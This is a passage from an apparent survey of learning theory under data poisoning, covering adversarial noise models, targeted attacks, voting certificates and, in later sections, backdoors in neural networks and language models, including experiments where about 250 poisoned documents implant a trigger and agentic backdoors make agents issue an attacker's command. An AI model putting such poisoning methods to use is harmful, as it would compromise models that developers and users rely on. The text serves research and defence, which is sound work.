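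To show that fast methods need more data, Diakonikolas and colleagues drew the outliers from evenly spaced values, including zero, with frequencies that follow a normal curve. Statistical queries can barely distinguish these outliers from ordinary normal noise, under which even a learner with unlimited time would need many more examples. If 99% of the responses are corrupt and d = 100, the table's formulas give 10,000 examples for a learner with unlimited time, 1,000,000 for the fast algorithm and 100,000 for the lower bound on fast algorithms. The lower bound exceeds the unlimited-time requirement only when the clean share, 1 − η, is below about 1/√d. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that fast algorithms need d/(1 − η)² examples, which would close the gap between the lower bound and the fast algorithm.

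All these lower bounds apply only to statistical-query algorithms, so a different kind of algorithm could still beat them. Gaussian elimination, for example, learns parity functions quickly from clean data, although every statistical-query algorithm for them is slow.

Fast estimators may also be less stable. Iverson and colleagues measured how far an estimate can move when an adversary alters ηn points of a given sample. Any estimator of a normal mean with the optimal error rate on clean data can move by at least order η + √(ηd/n). They give an estimator that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but it is not efficient to compute. Their efficient version has a worse rate.

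### Linear classifiers on yes-or-no attributes

For linear classifiers, the difficulty depends on the distribution of the inputs. Polynomial-time methods have existed for years for normal and similar continuous distributions. They assume that few inputs lie very close to any given hyperplane. This assumption fails when the inputs are lists of d attributes, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, because the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 0, for instance, contains exactly half of all inputs.

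*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method for this case, and it works under nasty noise. The method first identifies the few attributes with the most influence on the label. A known structural result implies that the remaining attributes either hardly matter or have a combined effect close to Gaussian noise, and the method tries both possibilities. It learns the weights of the influential attributes from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted examples, and fits the other weights by minimising a convex loss.

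The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and has error at most of order η^(1/c) + ε, but the proof has c = 25. At η = 0.01, η^(1/25) is 0.83, which is worse than the error of one half from random guessing. Even ignoring constants, the bound falls below one half only when η is below about 3 in 100 million. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think a smaller c may be possible. For now, the result shows that polynomial time is possible in principle.

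If the adversary can change only labels, an older algorithm gets within ε of the best linear classifier's error, but it runs in time about d^(1/ε²). There is strong evidence that this running time is close to optimal, because a substantially faster method would also give a faster way to learn parity functions from noisy data, which researchers have sought for decades with little success.

### Does a stronger adversary require a slower learner?

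The subsampling method of Blanc and Valiant protects a fast algorithm against an adaptive adversary without making the algorithm itself slower. It still runs on n examples, but the learner has to draw them at random from a pool of order

n⁴ (ln k)² / ε⁴,

where k is the number of values into which the adversary may turn any one example, counting no change as one of them. The success probability then changes by at most ε. If the adversary can only flip a binary label, k is 2. Even so, the pool for an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples is at least of order a trillion.

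Some increase in the number of examples is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to estimate the size of a catalogue of M films from random draws, and the adversary can delete a small share of them. Repeats start to appear after about √M draws, and the learner can estimate M from how many there are. An oblivious adversary cannot tell which draws will be repeats, but an adaptive one can delete them, and the learner then needs about M draws, up to logarithmic factors. For a million films, this raises the requirement from about 1,000 draws to about a million. In the worst case, therefore, a learner that needs n examples against an oblivious adversary needs between n² and n⁴ against an adaptive one. With infinitely many possible examples, k can be infinite and the theorem can fail. One learning task is possible with finitely many examples when the adversary adds data obliviously, but impossible when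 it adds data adaptively.

Blanc and colleagues asked a similar question about deletion: if a fast algorithm can learn a class under malicious noise, can a fast algorithm also learn it under nasty noise? With unlimited time, a learner can achieve an error of order η under either kind of noise. With limited time, the answer depends on whether the learner knows the input distribution.

If the learner has to work for every input distribution, the answer is still yes. First, subsampling reduces the nasty adversary to one that replaces the clean distribution D with some D′ within total variation distance η. D and D′ have a common part with probability 1 − η, which becomes a distribution D₀ when rescaled. D′ is then a mixture of D₀, with weight 1 − η, and arbitrary data, which is Huber contamination of D₀. A malicious-noise learner that works for every distribution has error at most ε on D₀, but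 it may also be wrong on everything the adversary deleted. This gives the total of (1 − η)ε + η from the conversion mentioned earlier, which the theorem achieves up to a factor of 1.01. Older techniques for malicious noise therefore carry over to nasty noise. One is a form of boosting, which combines classifiers that are barely better than chance into an accurate one. Another, from Kearns and Li, turns a fast learner that needs n clean examples into one that tolerates a noise rate of order (log n)/n. For n = 1,000, this is about 0.7%, whereas a sample of that size already contains one corrupted example on average at a rate of 0.1%.

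The argument fails if the learner works only for one particular D, because D₀ is then a different distribution. Blanc and colleagues assumed, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, they proved that for any ratio r, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. This holds even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

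In a simplified version of the construction, most labels look random to anyone without a secret key, and the labels in one small region encode the key with an error-correcting code. Suppose this region contains 10% of the inputs and only 1% of its labels are positive. A nasty adversary can hide the key by replacing those positive examples, which make up 0.1% of the data. A malicious adversary cannot choose to remove them, but it can add examples that contradict the labels in the region. The learner can detect these contradictions, treat those parts of the code as missing, and still recover the key if enough of the code remains. To hide the key, the malicious adversary has to contradict a large part of the region, which takes far more than 0.1% of the data.

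Many common algorithms ignore contradictory examples. Blanc and colleagues define this to mean that adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes the algorithm's output. A majority vote on each film has this property. So does any algorithm that uses the data only through averages of g(x)y for functions g of its choice, where the label y is 1 or −1, because the two examples contribute g(x) − g(x) = 0.

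For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, nasty noise is at most about twice as harmful as malicious noise. A nasty adversary can replace a genuine example with a fake one. A malicious adversary can achieve the same effect by adding two examples: the fake one, and a copy of the genuine one with the opposite label, which cancels it. So a fast algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution can be converted into a fast learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion of this kind can improve on η/2 by a constant factor.

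## What changes if the adversary knows the test point it wants to spoil?

A loan applicant who can slip false records into a bank's training data does not care about the bank's average error. The applicant wants one decision, on one application, to come out wrong. This is instance-targeted poisoning, which Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe as a game:

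1. The adversary chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one test example from it, all independently.
3. The adversary looks at all of them and changes up to ηn of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the result, without knowing the test example.
5. The learner fails if it misclassifies the test example.

The learner's error is now the probability that an adversary can spoil a random test example, choosing a different corruption of the training set for each one. Under nasty noise, the adversary must choose one corrupted training set for all test examples.

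A low average error therefore gives one person little assurance. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, each hypothesis labels one interval positive and everything else negative, and the true label is always negative. The learner labels as positive the longest open interval that contains no negative training example. With 1,000 training points spread at random, the longest gap covers about 0.75% of the range, and the average error is the same. Yet the adversary can spoil any test point that is not in the training set by adding correctly labelled points to the longer gaps until the gap around the test point is the longest. None of these attacks raises the average error, because they only break up longer gaps.

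### Subsampling and voting

Targeted attacks do not prevent learning if η goes to zero as the sample grows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved this for every class that is learnable from clean data, provided some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. They gave two methods.

One method trains on a random subsample of 1/√η examples, where η is the fraction of the training data that is corrupted. With 100 corrupted examples in a million, η is 0.0001, so the subsample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing a corrupted one. As η shrinks, the subsample grows and this chance falls. The method works only if the adversary cannot predict the subsample, since otherwise it would corrupt those 100 examples.

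The other method divides all the data into parts of about 1/√η training examples each, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. In the same example there are 10,000 parts, and the adversary can corrupt at most 100 of them, whether or not it knows how the learner divided the data.

For linear classifiers, however, Gao and colleagues showed that an adversary with any constant share η of the data can drive the error close to 1 if the learner's error on clean data goes to zero. In their construction, the positive examples lie on a circle, the negative ones lie on a parallel circle below it, and a plane through the point midway between the two centres separates them. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc around the test point and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly, so the data look exactly like clean data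 labelled by a different linear rule. A learner that would learn that rule from clean data also learns it here, and gets the test point wrong.

### The price of a constant share

The learner can avoid this problem by accepting an error on clean data that does not shrink to zero. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable error is then of order dη when some hypothesis has zero error.

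Their learner also partitions the data and takes a vote, but each part has about 1/(7η) examples, however large the sample. At η = 0.001, a million examples make about 7,000 parts of 143 examples each, and the adversary can alter at most 1,000 parts. Within each part, the learner runs the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose expected error on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), which is about 7dη for parts of this size. The probability that a sixth or more of the models would misclassify the test point on clean data is therefore at most 6 · 7dη = 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth of the models are wrong without any tampering, and the adversary can spoil at most another sixth, so the vote is correct.

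The factor d in the error is unavoidable. Suppose ten films on the film site each account for 0.19% of genuine reviews, η is 0.001, and the site already knows people's opinion of every other film. The remaining class then has VC dimension d = 10. In a million reviews, each of the ten films has about 1,900, and reversing half of them makes its verdicts evenly split. An adversary that does not know the test point has enough fake reviews to do this to only one film, so the site has to guess on 0.19% of test examples and its error is about 0.1%. A targeted adversary attacks whichever film the test example is about. The site then has to guess whenever the example is about any of the ten films, and its error is about 0.95%, or roughly dη.

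A vote among linear classifiers is generally not a linear classifier. If the learner must return a single linear classifier, the best guarantee that Hanneke and colleagues give is of order d³η, which is 1 at d = 10 and η = 0.001. Some input distributions are much easier. Gao and colleagues found that when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, a learner that returns a single linear classifier can succeed if η shrinks faster than 1/√d, and that otherwise no such learner can.

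### Predicting a coin toss

When even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, targeted attacks become far more damaging. In the simplest case there is one input with two possible labels, so learning amounts to predicting a coin toss. The adversary knows how the next toss will land and alters a share η of the n tosses in the training data. The learner sees these n tosses and predicts the next one.

Suppose the coin is fair, n is a million, η is 0.001 and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so it usually falls within 1,000 of half a million. The adversary can nearly always make the majority wrong by changing 1,000 tosses. The learner's error is about 98%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

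Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the coin's probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads changes continuously. For any sensible learner it also goes from 0 to 1, so at some bias it equals one half. For a coin with that bias, Talagrand's inequality implies that in almost every sequence of n tosses, changing at most about √(n ln n) of them is enough to produce either prediction. The adversary can therefore almost always force the wrong prediction, and the share of tosses it has to change goes to zero as n grows.

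Deterministic learners are still useful if the best hypothesis is nearly perfect. Hanneke and colleagues showed that a deterministic learner can keep its error below a constant multiple of the best hypothesis's error, plus a term of order dη. The constant must be at least 2, but the smallest achievable value is unknown.

Randomness greatly reduces the learner's error. If the learner takes the majority of 1,000 tosses chosen at random from the million, only about one of them is corrupted. One toss can change the majority only when the vote is nearly tied, so the error on the fair coin is about 52.5% instead of 98%. In general, a majority of about 1/η random tosses has excess error of order √η.

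### Why the coin costs √η

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that no learner can do better than order √η on the coin. Write F(p) for the probability that the learner predicts heads after n clean tosses of a coin with probability p of heads. If the next toss is heads, the adversary makes the training tosses look as if they came from a coin with probability p − η. If it is tails, the adversary makes them look like p + η. Either change alters a share of about η of the tosses. The excess error is then at least

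½ · (F(p + η) − F(p − η)).

A learner could keep this small by making F rise slowly, but then it would do badly on clean data. Suppose η = 0.01. If F(0.6) is below 3/4, the learner predicts tails more than a quarter of the time for a coin with p = 0.6. Each such prediction adds 0.2 to the error, so the excess is above 0.05 even without an attack. The same holds if F(0.4) is above 1/4. Otherwise, F rises by at least 1/2 between 0.4 and 0.6. If we divide that range into ten steps of width 0.02, F must rise by at least 0.05 over one of them. A coin with p at the midpoint of that step gives an excess of at least 0.025.

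For smaller η, there are about 1/√η steps between ½ − √η and ½ + √η, and the same argument gives an excess of order √η. The argument does not involve the sample size.

A class of VC dimension d contains d such coins, one for each input in a set that the class can label in every possible way. Each coin receives about n/d of the tosses, and the adversary can use all its corruptions on the coin that the test will use. It therefore controls a share dη of that coin's tosses, which raises the excess to order √(dη). The proof requires that the other coins carry no information about the target coin, so the adversary draws each coin's bias independently from a fixed list of hard cases.

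### Weighting hypotheses by their loss

Chornomaz and colleagues also found a learner that matches this rate for every class, up to logarithmic factors. A majority over a random subsample works for coins because one corrupted toss rarely changes the outcome. Other learning rules may change their output completely when one example changes. The new learner therefore uses all the data but chooses its hypothesis at random, with a preference for small losses. If the class has M hypotheses, it picks h with probability proportional to

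exp(−t · L(h)),

where L(h) is the average loss of h on the corrupted sample and t = √(ln M / η).

The number t controls a trade-off between training loss and robustness to corruption. When t is very large, the learner almost always picks the hypothesis with the smallest training loss, as ERM does, and a few corrupted examples can change its choice. When t is near zero, the data barely affect its choice. The adversary can change each average loss by at most η, which changes the probability of each hypothesis by a factor of at most exp(2tη) and the probability of any prediction on a test point by at most order tη. Choosing at random adds at most (ln M)/t to the training loss. At the chosen t, both terms are of order √(η ln M).

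For the coin, M is 2, and t is about 26 when η = 0.001. If 55% of the tosses are heads, the learner predicts heads with probability 93%. If the tosses are evenly split, an adversary that changes 0.1% of them moves the probability from 50% to only about 51.3%.

If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list of hypotheses. It draws a random subsample of order √(d/η) examples, lists all the ways the class can label them, and keeps one hypothesis for each labelling. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, the subsample has about 100 examples, and probably none of them is corrupted. The exponential weighting then chooses among the listed hypotheses using the rest of the data.

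The table compares the two rates at these values. Where no hypothesis is perfect, the figures are excess errors over the best one.

| | Some hypothesis is perfect | No hypothesis is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without constants | dη = 0.01 | √(dη) = 0.1 |
| Proved upper bound | 42dη = 0.42 | 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)) ≈ 20 |
| Proved lower bound | dη/32 ≈ 0.0003 | √(dη)/36 ≈ 0.003 |
| Can a deterministic learner reach the rate? | yes | no |

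An error bound of 20 is vacuous, since no error exceeds 1. At d = 10, the bound falls below 1 only when η is less than about 4 in 10 million. The theorems establish how the error scales with d and η, but in the first column they leave its size uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

### If the adversary sees the random bits

The coin-toss learners above keep their random choices private. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any guarantee against an adversary that does not see those choices is also achievable against one that sees them before it corrupts the data. This holds even though revealing the choices makes a learner in effect deterministic, and deterministic learners can fail almost completely.

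Suppose a learner would predict "like" for the test film with probability 90% after clean training, and the worst permitted corruption lowers this to 88%. If viewers do like the film, the learner fails 12% of the time under that corruption. The new version draws a single number r between 0 and 1, shows it to everyone, and predicts "like" whenever r is at most the original learner's probability of "like". Whatever r is, the adversary's best attack is still to lower this probability to 88%. The learner then fails only if r is above 0.88, which again happens 12% of the time.

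For each value of r there is still some coin on which the learner almost always fails. But the adversary must choose the coin in the first move, before the learner draws r, so it cannot match the coin to r.

### One distribution, many sample sizes

Most lower bounds in learning theory allow a different hard distribution for every sample size, so the error on any one distribution may eventually fall well below the bound. Chornomaz and colleagues ruled this out for targeted poisoning. In the coin example with η = 0.01, the same twelve coins (the ten midpoints and the two ends of the range) work for every n, in that at least one of them gives an excess of at least 0.025. Since there are only twelve coins, at least one must do so for infinitely many n, though its excess may still be small at other sample sizes.

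### Poison with correct labels

The attack on the interval learner added only correctly labelled points. Blum and colleagues studied this kind of adversary in general, for classes in which some hypothesis is perfect. It is the monotone adversary with knowledge of the test point. ERM's average error is still low, but the share of test points that the adversary could spoil may be large.

For some classes, the right choice of learner removes the danger. For intervals, the learner can predict the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples. Additional correctly labelled examples can extend this interval only over points that are positive, so they never create a new mistake. The same idea works for any class in which the overlap of two positive regions is also the positive region of some hypothesis. Every class of VC dimension 1 also has a safe learner.

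Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions cannot be learned reliably against this adversary. In three dimensions, suppose the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere and the positive ones form a round cap, including its rim. All the training and test examples lie on the rim. The adversary chooses a second cap of the same size that touches the first only at the test point, and adds examples from the second rim, correctly labelled negative. Two linear rules now fit all the data. One labels the first cap positive and everything else negative, and the other labels the second cap negative and everything else positive. They disagree about the test point, so the learner can only guess. More data does not help, because the adversary can add as many examples as the learner has.

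This attack depends on examples that lie exactly on the boundary. If all genuine examples lie some distance from it, linear classifiers become learnable again, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. With inputs in a ball of radius about 1, a margin parameter of 1/8 and 5,000 dimensions, the lower bound for keeping the share of test points the adversary can spoil below 1% is more than 10^16 examples. On clean data, on the order of 500,000 are enough. Support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin, can need exponentially many examples even if the adversary adds only one point.

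Support vector machines have error of order d/n on clean data, so the best clean-data rate does not imply safety. The converse holds for deterministic learners. Blum and colleagues proved that if such a learner's spoilable share goes to zero for every target and distribution, then for a fixed class it does so at a rate of 1/n, without the logarithmic factor that ERM can incur.

If the adversary can add at most T points, the learner can again defend itself by voting. It trains on 10T + 1 separate blocks of data, and about dT/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the share of test points the adversary can spoil below ε. For some classes, no learner can succeed with fewer. Setting η = T/n gives the dη rate again. The same algorithm also withstands T wrongly labelled points, so in the worst case over classes, forcing the adversary to label its examples correctly gains the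 learner almost nothing.

### Certificates for single predictions

The rates above apply to a random test point. A partition vote can also give a guarantee, called a certificate, for one particular prediction. Levine and Feizi introduced the method as Deep Partition Aggregation. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a partition according to its content, and the learner trains one model on each partition.

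Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 160 votes for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and 30 spread over other labels. An altered partition can change only its own model's vote. At worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 100 by two. Up to 49 altered partitions therefore cannot change the answer, because the vote is still at least 111 to 109, but 50 could produce a tie.

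Adding or deleting an example alters one partition. Replacing an example can alter two, the one the old example leaves and the one the new example joins, so the certificate covers 49 additions or deletions but only 24 replacements. The certificate holds for any type of model, including neural networks, provided each model depends only on its own partition. It also applies to training data that is already contaminated. If at most 49 partitions are corrupt, training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

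The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The certificate also does not ensure that most predictions have a wide lead, which requires models that are accurate on small samples. When some hypothesis is perfect, the learner of Hanneke and colleagues is certified to withstand on the order of ηn changes to the training data for all but a fraction of order dη of test points.

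More partitions let the vote withstand more corrupted examples, but leave each model with less data. If a learner needs 200 clean examples to be accurate, 50,000 examples make 250 useful partitions, and the vote can withstand a number of corrupted examples proportional to 250. The lethal dose conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, states that if the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to predict accurately, then the most corrupted examples any learner can tolerate in a training set of n is of order n/k. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor, and better protection has to come from models that learn from less data.

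Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture in several special cases and left the general statement open. The worst-case rates for VC classes are consistent with it. When some hypothesis is perfect, a learner needs about d/ε clean examples to reach error ε. Under the conjecture, it can then tolerate about εn/d corrupted examples, which matches the dη rate. When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner needs about d/ε² clean examples, which gives √(dη). These rates do not prove the conjecture, because they concern the hardest distribution for each class and the conjecture applies to each learning task separately.

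## How far does the theory reach for neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights, also called parameters. Most of the error bounds for classifiers are useful only if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, which is far from true for large networks. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) start from the well-known observation that such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

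A class that can label n training points in every possible way has VC dimension at least n. When the VC dimension equals n, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality bounds the gap between training error and true error by about 3.7, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. A tighter inequality would not help, because such a class can contain networks that fit every training label, including the corrupted ones, and are wrong on almost every other input. A useful theorem has to assume more about the data or about which of the fitting networks the learner picks.

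ERM over a small class usually misclassifies some of the fake reviews, because no simple rule fits both them and the genuine ones. A large network can fit both kinds, so it predicts the adversary's label on each corrupted input. Its error on new data depends on how much each false label affects its predictions for similar inputs.

### Networks that fit the false labels

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) analyses two-layer networks that start from random weights and learn by gradient descent until they fit every training label, including the corrupted ones. It proves that these networks still reach the best test error any method can guarantee for such data, even when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the labels. The training method is realistic, but practical networks have many more layers. The proof also requires the two classes to form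 well-separated clusters with thin tails, and it assumes the adversary cannot change the inputs.

Madhow and Wang allow any number of layers but study a learner that nobody could run. It considers every setting of the weights, within some range, that fits the training data, and picks one uniformly at random. Suppose the network has L layers of W units, and a smaller network with l layers of w units already computes the true function. On clean data, the random network's error is at most of order

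w · l · W · L / n,

up to logarithms. With W = 1,000, L = 10, w = 10 and l = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million parameters.

The proof compares volumes of weight settings. One can copy the small network into the large one and switch off the remaining units. The outgoing weights of those units can then take any value without effect, so a large volume of settings computes the true function. A setting that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n clean examples with probability at most exp(−tn). With enough data, the good settings therefore take up far more volume than the bad ones that still fit.

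If an adversary sees the inputs and then alters a share η of the labels, the small network no longer fits the data. Madhow and Wang add a narrow spike to the network at each corrupted point and repeat the volume argument. This adds a term of order Wη to the error bound, ignoring logarithms and the depth of the small network. At W = 1,000, the bound is vacuous when η is 0.1%. For constant η, the network's depth must also grow in proportion to n, and the bound holds only over a range of sample sizes, since it eventually grows like log n. The theorem shows that the architecture alone favours networks that generalise, but it gives no guarantee for gradient descent.

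### Backdoors and memorisation capacity

A backdoor is a response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. The adversary plants it by poisoning the training data and later adds the trigger to inputs of its choice. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains why this can work even if only a tiny share of the data is poisoned.

Suppose the film site uses a linear classifier, and one of its features records whether an odd symbol appears in the description. No genuine description contains the symbol, so genuine reviews provide no information about that feature's weight. The adversary adds reviews of films that people dislike, puts the symbol in each description, and labels the reviews "like". The classifier can fit both the genuine and the added reviews by keeping the correct weights for the other features and giving the symbol a large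 positive weight.

ERM then returns some rule that makes no mistakes on either the genuine examples or the poisoned ones. Manoj and Blum apply the standard clean-data bound to each group separately. With enough genuine examples, the rule is accurate on ordinary inputs. The attack works on all but a share ε of triggered inputs if the number of poisoned examples is at least of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

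where d is the VC dimension. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants. The number of genuine examples does not appear in the formula, so 10,000 poisoned examples are enough among a million genuine ones or among a billion.

The attack fails if genuine data cover all the inputs that the trigger can produce, because the false labels then contradict genuine ones. Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity, which measures how far a class can memorise arbitrary labels on inputs outside the genuine distribution. It depends on the class, the data and the triggers available to the adversary. They prove that this capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable in their model, and that some natural problems are not vulnerable. They also show, under further assumptions, that learning a classifier without the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding and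 deleting the poisoned examples.

A model can have a low average error and still contain a working backdoor, because risk is an average over genuine inputs. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of those inputs, the backdoor can add at most p to the risk. If p is one in a million, a clean test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing the trigger.

The theorem applies to any learner that fits all its training data, including a neural network, but only if the number of genuine examples and the number of poisoned examples each exceed the VC dimension. Networks that can fit arbitrary labels do not meet this condition. For them, the theorem suggests how backdoors work but does not predict how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

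Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved bounds specifically for neural networks. Here the adversary adds a trigger to a share α of the training images in one class and leaves their labels correct. If that class makes up 10% of the data, α = 0.1 means that η = 0.01. With K classes, the error on clean images is at most

(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (training error) + a term of order √(K W² L² / ((1 − α)² n)),

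plus a smaller term for the failure probability. If the network fits all its training data, the first term is zero. For ten classes, W = 1,000, L = 10, α = 0.1 and a million images, the second term is about 35, ignoring constants. It falls below 1 only with more than 1.2 billion images.

A second theorem by Yu and colleagues bounds how often the backdoor fails. Roughly, the trigger must look much the same on every image, must mislead a network trained on clean data, and must affect the trained network in much the same way with or without the image behind it. The failure rate is then at most of order 1/α times the training loss, plus terms for the network's complexity and for how closely the trigger meets these conditions. Both theorems hold for any training method, including those used in practice, but the clean-error bound is vacuous at practical sizes.

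### Do more parameters help the adversary?

Extra parameters can help the adversary even in linear and logistic regression, as Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality*. The learner defends itself with robust gradient descent, using either the geometric median of the gradients or an average that first shortens the long ones. Hoang showed that the adversary can pick any model it likes and make it a stationary point, where training stops, if the number of parameters d satisfies

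d ≥ 169 · ((1 − η)/η)².

With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

Against the geometric median, the adversary adds examples that its chosen model fits perfectly, so their gradients at that model are zero. The median stays at zero as long as the combined pull of the honest gradients away from zero is no greater than the number of poisoned examples. In high dimensions, a random honest gradient is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move, so its average pull in that direction is at most 12/√d. Adding a small allowance for chance gives the threshold.

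The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. It also requires about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters, although Hoang gives a variant for smaller samples. It shows that training would stop if it reached the adversary's model, but does not show that training would reach that model.

Hoang suggests that other ways of combining gradients may also fail. For linear regression with normal covariates, however, the optimal error is of order √(d/n) + η, which does not grow with d if n grows in proportion to d, so the threshold in that setting is a weakness of the two defences and not an unavoidable result of having many parameters. Hoang discusses neural networks only informally.

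### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

The largest experiment on this question is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

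The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

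In other fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the thresholds differed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for making models comply with harmful requests, across data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in an agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 was 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

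Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted during pretraining survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

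In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command. The table shows how often the agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts when the trigger was a rare string.

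| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The first three rows are single runs in which larger models had more clean data. The last row averages three runs per size, all with the same amount of data. The results are too noisy to show whether a constant number of documents is enough for this behaviour, but 250 clearly are not. With a different trigger, a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary use, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. With about 500,000 documents using that trigger, larger models were more vulnerable, and the attack succeeded on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts as model size increased.

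Ordinary tests did not reveal these backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, Hu and colleagues never saw a post-trained poisoned model issue the attacker's command.

### What a constant count means for bounds in η

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, the share η it needs goes to zero as the training set grows. A guarantee for every η below 1% is then little reassurance. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 1% of the training data is 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,000 times as many as the gibberish attack used.

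This is consistent with the theorems in which error vanishes along with η, because those theorems concern average error and rely on genuine examples outnumbering false ones on the inputs that matter for that average. If the trigger never occurs in genuine text, every training example that contains it is poisoned, however large n is. The number of poisoned examples that suffices in Manoj and Blum's theorem is also independent of n, but it grows with the VC dimension. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number needed stayed about the same while the number of parameters grew more than twentyfold. No theorem yet explains this for networks trained by gradient descent.

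Average performance does depend on the poisoned share η. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if the loss varies smoothly with η and the weights, the clean-data loss generally rises in proportion to η². Poisoning moves the best weights by an amount of order η, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move has only a second-order effect. In the paper's own pretraining runs, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of η, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

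Halder and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on rare, extreme examples, but they can work it out exactly only for a simplified linear model. In one case, the excess risk grows like η if each parameter has many relevant clean examples, but like √η if it has only a few, because a single poisoned example can dominate that parameter. For 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, even √η is only about 0.1%, so a backdoor of that size could easily go unnoticed in the clean loss.

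Partition certificates are stated as a number of poisoned documents, but to withstand 250 added documents, the developer would have to train at least 501 separate models, each on about half a billion of the 260 billion tokens.

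## Can item scores be recovered from corrupted pairwise comparisons?

In many ranking problems, the data are pairwise comparisons. For example, a viewer says which of two films was better instead of rating each one, and the learner looks for scores that explain all the answers. A film's score depends on the scores of the films it beat, which depend in turn on the films they beat, so a fake comparison between two films can change the scores of others.

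### The model and the comparison graph

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model gives each item i a positive weight w_i. Item i then beats item j with probability

w_i / (w_i + w_j).

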